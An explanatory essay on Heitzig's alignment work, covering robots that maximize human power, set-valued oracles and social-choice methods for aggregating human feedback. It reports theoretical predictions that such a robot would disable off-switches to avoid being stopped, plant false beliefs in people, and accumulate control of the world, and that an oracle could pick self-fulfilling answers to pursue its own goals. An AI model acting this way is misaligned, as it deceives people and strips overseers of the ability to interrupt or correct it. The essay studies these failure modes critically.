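The only experiment in the two papers takes place in a small grid world with one robot and one simulated human. The human's goal is to reach a green square behind a locked door that the human cannot open. The robot has no information about this goal and treats every open cell as a possible goal.

The program first learned how the human would behave for each possible destination, and then trained the robot to increase the human's power. In all five training runs, which started from different random seeds, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way.

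This shows that a robot can learn a useful chain of actions without a reward for the human's actual goal, but it is weak evidence for the rest of the theory. The grid has only one human, so the robot never has to divide power between people, and it has no way to deceive anyone or resist a shutdown. Almost any measure of the human's options would also favour opening the door.

### Off-switches, false beliefs and power for the robot

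Heitzig and Potham predict behaviour that many people would find alarming. In a 2025 example, a person can attain 100 goals with a robot's help. At each step there is a 1 percent chance that the person would press a pause button and a 1 percent chance that they would press a button that destroys the robot. The robot disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help for good. It leaves the pause button on unless the person could attain only about one goal without the robot's help. If the chance of destruction falls to 0.1 percent, the robot leaves both buttons on, provided the person could attain at least 92 goals alone.

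The 2026 proof treats the same problem with power in bits, but its formulas handle those bits as if they were numbers of goals. The difference matters for very capable robots. Suppose the robot's help is worth d bits, a working pause button adds one bit, ξ × η = 1, and the robot hardly discounts the future. It then prefers a pause button to no button only if

p (2^d − 1) < 1

where p is the chance of a pause at each step. Help worth 10 bits multiplies the number of goals a person can attain by about 1,000. A robot that useful would disable the button if it expected a pause more than about once in 1,000 steps. So the more people gain from the robot, the less it lets them interrupt it.

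The robot may also deceive people about one another. In another of the 2025 examples, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each attains their goal with probability 3/4. If only one cooperates, that person succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other is certain to succeed. If neither cooperates, each succeeds with probability 1/6. A person who expects the other to refuse does better by cooperating, so the robot can get both to cooperate by making each falsely believe that the other will refuse. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this raises their combined power by about 1.5 bits compared with the outcome under correct beliefs.

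Risky choices are another problem. Suppose a robot could give someone with 100 attainable goals a pill that causes a permanent coma. With a discount of 1 percent per step, it would give them the pill only if the chance of their taking it at each step were below about one in a million. Few people would object to that, but the same reasoning would make the robot reluctant to help with mountaineering or anything else that people knowingly do at some risk to their future.

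The robot can also gain power without seeking it. Heitzig and Potham imagine boxes of switches, where each switch controls some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot gives people the switches they can read and moves on to the next box, because handing over the others would only waste time. It ends up controlling more of the world than people do. If it had to flip its own switches to reach the next box, it would flip them.

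If the metric is right, it is unclear whether these actions are undesirable, because the robot takes them only when they increase human power as the metric measures it. But people want to be able to destroy a robot mainly in case its metric or world model is wrong, and the robot's calculation leaves that case out.

One proposed fix is to have the robot plan as if there were a small chance that it would break down or turn into an agent that minimizes human power. The chance of a breakdown would give it a reason not to make people dependent on it, and the chance of corruption could make a working destroy button valuable. To discourage deception, the authors suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot expects them to do. They have not tested either fix and call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

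### Other ways to help without knowing the goal

An older measure, also called empowerment, is the channel capacity between a person's actions and the resulting states, which is the most information the actions can carry about what happens next. Someone with k options, each certain to lead to a different outcome, has log₂ k bits by either measure. But channel capacity assumes the person chooses perfectly, so a robot that maximized it would make menus as long as possible and never ask for confirmation.

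Channel capacity also describes one person at a time. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) finds that, even in very simple settings, a simulated assistant that learns to help one user can reduce the empowerment of a bystander acting in the same environment. This supports Heitzig and Potham's decision to count everyone affected.

But their approach is harder to apply to today's systems because it needs an explicit world model. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a simpler method for language models. The assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a program and leaves the important design decisions to the human.

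In an assistance game, by contrast, the AI tries to learn what the person wants. It starts out uncertain about the person's utility function and updates its beliefs as they interact. This requires a true utility function that the AI can identify, which Heitzig and Potham doubt. But a measure of power that ignores people's actual goals can give trivial choices more weight than important ones. If a world model distinguishes 1,024 shades of fence paint, someone who can choose freely among them gets 10 bits, while the choice between having a hospital and not having one gives only one bit. Heitzig and Potham recognize that the way the model divides up goals can distort the measure. They suggest making every state of the model a goal, but someone still has to decide which states to distinguish. They also suggest weighting goals by how likely people are to have them, which would make their approach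 somewhat more like an assistance game.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The robot depends on predictions about people, and people may behave differently once they learn of a prediction. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) illustrates this with an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. A founder asks it how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. If the oracle answers 10 percent, investors hold back and 10 percent turns out to be correct. An answer of 90 percent would also be self-fulfilling, and so would 80 percent, though less stably. By choosing among these answers, the oracle would be choosing the startup's chance of success. A capable system might learn to choose the answers that further its own goals.

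The founder could ask what would happen if nobody read the answer, but she is going to read it, so the reply would describe the wrong world. Heitzig's solution is to have the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a fixed rule. Let f(C) be the probability of success if the oracle announces the set C. The oracle must report the smallest set that satisfies

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

This means that C contains exactly the probabilities that can result when readers narrow the answer down to some part C′ of C and act on that. Enlarging C keeps its existing parts and adds new ones, so it can only add to these probabilities. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a smallest such set therefore always exists.

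If the oracle may report only intervals, its answer is often simple. Suppose the startup would succeed with probability 0.4 if the oracle gave no answer. Announcing 0.4 would discourage investors and lower the probability, announcing that lower figure would reduce it further, and so on down to 0.1. The oracle then reports the interval from 0.1 to 0.4, provided that higher forecasts never reduce the chance of success and a range of forecasts never causes a more extreme reaction than the single values in it would.

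The founder never learns that 0.9 was possible. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling value would show her this, but its answer would be much wider. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better and how an oracle could learn people's reactions to answers it has never given. Under this method, the designers make the choice instead of the oracle, and they can at least make it in public. Heitzig and Potham mention the method as a possible remedy for their robot's predictions, but they do not work out how the robot would plan with sets of probabilities.

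### Is this still a case against maximizing?

SatisfIA's main hypothesis was that a powerful AI must not maximize any function of the state or history of the world, which would include long-term human power. Heitzig has not announced a change of mind. In his profile for the Future of Life Institute, he says only that he moved on to human disempowerment after exploring satisficing with several criteria. According to the abstract of his talk on the 2025 paper for the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, an agent that fully maximized the paper's metric of human power would be "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity, relative to its world model and its definition of power. He still recommends soft maximization because the model may be wrong and the metric may miss aspects of power, which is his old argument against maximizing applied to his own objective.

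The soft rule is not new either. SatisfIA's agents used a similar formula to weigh their safety criteria, but only to choose among actions that kept an aspiration within reach. In the new design, the soft rule is the robot's only limit. A robot that follows the rule also exactly maximizes another quantity, expected Q plus 1/β times the randomness of its choice in bits. So whether the rule avoids the danger depends on the size of β.

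Suppose the robot has 1,000 equally good actions and one disastrous action that it mistakenly rates two bits higher than the good ones. With β = 5, the disastrous action is 1,024 times as likely as any single good one, so the robot takes it about half the time. With β = 1, the risk falls to 0.4 percent, but the robot is then only four times as likely to take a good action as one it correctly rates two bits worse. A quantilizer limits how much more likely any plan can become, whereas under soft maximization a larger overestimate always makes an action more likely.

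A low β also has dangers. If some of the switches in the box example destroy the world, a softly maximizing robot will sometimes flip one by mistake. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot should plan as if it were more error-prone than it is, and then act with a higher β. The predictions about commitments and off-switches come from proofs in which β is infinite, so they apply to the full maximizer that Heitzig advises against building. A soft maximizer would sometimes disable a pause button even when keeping it scores higher on the metric.

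The 2026 paper also sketches a design closer to his earlier work. The robot would assist its user, but only through actions that are not expected to reduce long-term human power below its present level. In some situations, no available action might meet this limit.

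## How should the differing values of many people be combined to guide an AI?

People disagree about how an AI should behave, and companies already settle these disagreements whenever they train a chatbot on human ratings. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns from many of these choices to score answers. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

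The standard reward model treats raters as noisy observers of one shared truth. If r is an answer's score, the model predicts that a rater will prefer answer y to answer z with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y)))

When raters really want different things, fitting this formula amounts to counting votes, so it falls under social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences or judgements into one decision. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show that, with unlimited comparisons and no restrictions on the scores, the reward model follows the Borda voting rule. It ranks answers by their Borda score, which is how often a random rater prefers the answer to a random alternative. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the score, so answers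 that win more often get higher scores.

Suppose 55 percent of raters like answer A best and 45 percent like answer B best. Each group thinks the other's favourite is useless, but finds a third answer, C, almost as good as its own favourite. A wins 55 percent of its comparisons, C wins 50 percent and B wins 45 percent. The reward model puts A first, because pairwise choices don't show how much anyone likes an answer.

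Training then enlarges A's small lead. In theory, the trained chatbot gives each answer with a probability proportional to the answer's original probability times e^(βr), which is a form of soft maximization. If the three answers started out equally likely, a β of 20 would make the chatbot give answer A about 93 percent of the time. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers replace the raters' choices with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. The size of the minority then has no effect on the scores.

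### Why no rule is neutral

Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, give an example with nine voters. Four rank the options x, y, z, three rank them y, z, x, and two rank them z, x, y. Six of the nine prefer x to y, seven prefer y to z, and five prefer z to x. Whichever option wins, a majority would rather have another one.

Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first-place votes, elects x. But without y on the ballot, z would have beaten x by five votes to four, even if nobody's opinion of x or z changed.

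In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet three conditions without making one person a dictator. The rule must turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking, it must respect unanimous preferences, and its ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Designers usually give up the last condition, and they can do so in many ways, so a developer who chooses a voting rule is making a value judgement.

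### The case for using social choice theory

Heitzig and eleven co-authors wrote the position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024), which grew out of a 2023 workshop in Berkeley. They argue that developers should choose their voting rule openly. To show how the choice can affect the outcome, they give an example of 23 ballots from which three well-known rules elect three different winners.

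Ideally, everyone a system affects would have a say. Since that is rarely feasible, the paper suggests drawing a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect or delegate to representatives. Developers have instead mostly recruited raters through online labour platforms. Raters could give their input as comparisons, rankings, numerical ratings, general principles or free text. The input should be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable for training.

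The paper describes several ways to combine the input. In one, a jury ranks the answers to each prompt, a voting rule combines the rankings into a collective one, and the reward model learns from that. In another, a model learns to predict how people with different characteristics would rate an answer, and the developer combines the predicted ratings of a representative population. In a third, simulated people from that population vote to choose an answer, either to create training examples or each time the chatbot replies.

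The first two methods may make the score fairer, but they still train the chatbot to maximize it, so they don't meet Heitzig's objection to maximizing. Aspirations with several metrics would meet that objection.

The properties a voting rule needs depend on its use. One that matters for chatbots is independence of clones, which means that adding near-copies of an option should not change which of the other options wins. The Borda count lacks this property. Suppose the only answers are A and B, with A ahead by 55 to 45, and someone adds a paraphrase of B that everyone finds slightly worse. A still wins 55 percent of its comparisons, but B now wins 72.5 percent and overtakes A, because B always beats its paraphrase. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models produce many such near-copies, so an answer's score can depend on how many versions of it the developer sampled.

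Raters may also vote strategically. Suppose two raters give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. The third rater can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6. Conitzer and colleagues point out that every reasonable rule sometimes rewards dishonesty, although the median is immune in this simple case. They leave open whether all raters should count equally, since some may be more experienced and others may copy their neighbours.

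### Making compromise safe with MaxParC

Heitzig studied disagreement before he worked on AI. In 2007 he asked a mailing list of voting experts which method would elect a good compromise instead of the majority's favourite, even if people voted strategically. According to Heitzig and Simmons, it soon became clear that no deterministic method would do this but some lotteries would.

The simplest lottery is the random ballot. Everyone names one option, and the option on a randomly drawn ballot wins. Each group's chance of winning equals its share of the voters. Voters gain nothing by lying, but they also have no reason to name a compromise.

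Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, add conditional promises to this lottery. In their method, Maximal Partial Consensus or MaxParC, voters rate every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 30 means "I approve this option if fewer than 30 percent of voters don't." A rating of 0 means never, and 100 means always. The count has three steps:

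1. For each option, sort the ballots from the lowest rating to the highest. Find the first ballot whose rating is greater than the percentage of ballots with lower ratings. That voter and everyone further up the list approve the option.
2. Draw one ballot at random.
3. Among the options that this voter approves, the one with the most approvals overall wins. If there is a tie, the higher average rating decides.

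In this example, 100 voters decide between A, B and C from the earlier example. Each voter values their favourite at 1, the compromise C at 0.8 and the other side's favourite at 0. They all rate their favourite at 100, C at 80 and the other side's favourite at 0. Everyone then approves C, so C wins whichever ballot is drawn.

| Method | Result | Value to the 55 | Value to the 45 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
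| Majority rule | A wins | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Random ballot | A 55%, B 45% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.505 |
| MaxParC | C wins | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Rules that add up ratings would also elect C if everyone rated honestly, but the majority could get A instead by rating C at 0. Under MaxParC, the majority can secure only a 55 percent chance of A on its own, so it does better to support C if it values C at more than 0.55.

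The minority can exploit ratings of 80, however. If 44 of the 45 minority voters changed their rating of C to 0, the other 56 voters would still approve it. C would then win with 56 percent probability and B with 44 percent, so the minority would gain at the majority's expense. The safe choice is for everyone to rate C at 1, because a single refusal then cancels all the approvals and brings back the lottery between A and B, which is worse for both sides. Heitzig and colleagues prove for a similar case with three factions that no coalition of factions can gain by changing such ballots.

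Such caution makes the compromise fragile, because one stubborn or careless voter can undo it for the other 99. If voters gave ratings of 10 instead, the compromise would survive nine such voters, but nine voters could also exploit the rest. Heitzig and Simmons acknowledge that there is also a bad equilibrium, in which everyone supports only their favourite and no single voter can improve the result.

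MaxParC also allows partial agreement. If a third group dislikes the compromise, the compromise gets the combined share of the groups that support it, and the third group's share stays with its own favourite.

The papers study a second method, the Nash Lottery, which chooses the winning probabilities that maximize the sum of the logarithms of voters' expected ratings. If a share s of voters supports only A and the rest only B, A's probability p maximizes s log p + (1 − s) log (1 − p), so p equals s and each group's power is again proportional to its size. Heitzig and colleagues prefer MaxParC because people can tally it by hand and it relies less on chance. Under the Nash Lottery, a higher rating for one option can also raise another option's chances.

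### Tests on simulated and real voters

Heitzig and colleagues simulated almost three million decisions to compare ten voting methods, with lazy, sincere and strategic voters. Average satisfaction, on a scale from 0 (a voter's worst option) to 100 (their favourite), was about 67 under most majority methods, 61 under MaxParC and 57 under the random ballot. Strategic voters gained no clear advantage over lazy ones.

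Heitzig and his coauthors write that MaxParC rarely decides by chance. But in their simulations, one option was certain to win in only about 19 percent of decisions. On average, the most likely option had a 69 percent chance of winning.

They also argue that fairness requires only a small average loss. In more than three quarters of the decisions, the gap between the average and the worst-off voter under range voting, which adds up ratings, was at least seven times the average loss from switching to MaxParC. This comparison leaves out how much of the gap MaxParC would close. It also uses expected values before the draw. If the lottery picks B, the majority ends up as badly off as the minority would be under majority rule. A lottery provides equal prospects but not equal results, and Heitzig writes in his profile on an online forum that he cares about both.

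Heitzig and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 616 paid participants in 2021. In groups of five, participants chose among ways of dividing money, first in eight rounds of plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins, and then in eight rounds of MaxParC. They could choose the method for the last two rounds. About 68 percent agreed that MaxParC was fair, but only 32 percent chose it, compared with the 45 percent that the researchers had predicted for rational, self-interested players. Participants whose interests usually matched the majority's were much more likely to choose plurality voting. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research describes the results more favorably on its *vodle* page, saying that almost half of the participants preferred the new method.

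Average earnings were 35.5 points per round under MaxParC and 36.3 under plurality voting, so MaxParC did not bring people the higher earnings expected from compromise. In about half of the rounds, computer players programmed to play the equilibrium strategy filled empty places, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether five people would find the compromise by themselves.

Heitzig's team has built MaxParC into vodle, a free web app whose first working version dates from June 2022. As he explains in *Announcing vodle, a web app for consensus-aiming collective decisions*, participants can watch the results and change their ratings until a deadline. Anyone can add an option, which gives people in a divided group a reason to invent compromises. A group can also use the shares to divide a budget without a lottery.

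### Could MaxParC train a chatbot?

Heitzig has proposed this only in outline. His slide *Reinforcement Learning from Collective Human Feedback (RLCHF)* suggests that raters assess several possible answers to each prompt and that vodle turn their ratings into a collective decision. A model of collective preferences would learn from these decisions and guide the chatbot's training. In a forum comment he also announced experiments on "collective RLHF", but no published results seem to have followed. The joint position paper does not recommend MaxParC.

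The slide does not explain what happens to the lottery, so its consequences have to be inferred from the method. Suppose raters split 55 to 45 and there is no compromise. If the developer uses the winning probabilities as scores and the chatbot maximizes them, it will always give the majority's answer, and the minority will lose its share of power. The developer could avoid this by training the chatbot to imitate answers drawn from the lottery. Chatbots already choose their words partly at random, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that varied answers to controversial questions might be fairer than always giving the same one.

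But proportional power is dangerous if some answers are harmful. If 2 percent of raters insisted on such an answer, a chatbot that followed the lottery would give it about 20,000 times in a million replies. Heitzig and colleagues recognize that stubborn voters can sometimes get extreme results, so they require that no option violate basic rights. For a chatbot, someone would have to remove the unacceptable answers before the vote, and people disagree about which answers are unacceptable. The authors recommend their method mainly for frequent, low-stakes decisions, so it would suit decisions about a chatbot's tone better than decisions about its rules on weapons.

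MaxParC also can't correct a biased selection of raters. If a group makes up 45 percent of the public but 20 percent of the raters, it gets 20 percent of the power. Online, one person might also vote through several accounts.

Scale is another difficulty. People can vote on a few answers to each of thousands of prompts, but a chatbot faces an unlimited variety. For prompts nobody voted on, a model has to generalize from the votes, and the theorems about MaxParC don't cover that model. Halpern and colleagues stress that even if a reward model has good voting properties, the chatbot it produces may not have them.

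Their survey also covers Nash learning from human feedback, which skips the scores and looks for a chatbot whose answers raters prefer to any rival's at least half the time. They report that it achieves the best possible guarantees for overall welfare. But in the example with A, B and C, it would always give answer A, because 55 percent of raters prefer A to each alternative, so the welfare guarantee doesn't give minorities proportional power.

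### Are preferences too thin?

All these methods start from people's preferences. *Full-stack alignment*, a 2025 paper that Heitzig co-signed, argues that preferences are too thin a basis for alignment and calls for thicker models of value. A rater in a hurry may pick the more flattering of two answers even though they care about honesty, and the reward model is trained on that choice without any information about the reasons behind it. Heitzig's measure of human power includes even less about what people value, since it ignores which goals they actually have.

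Conitzer and colleagues accept that people often lack settled preferences but doubt that anyone can safely correct for this. A developer who claims to know people's "true" values could use the claim to discard inconvenient feedback. One compromise they propose is to have raters justify their rankings by choosing from a fixed list of principles. The system would learn to judge answers by each principle separately before combining the judgements.

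This would capture more than a click does, but someone would have to write the list, and people who share principles can still weigh them differently. A voting rule is therefore still needed, even with thicker information about values. That information may be more useful before the vote, because MaxParC can elect a compromise only if somebody has thought of one, and people who know why the two sides disagree can do that more easily.
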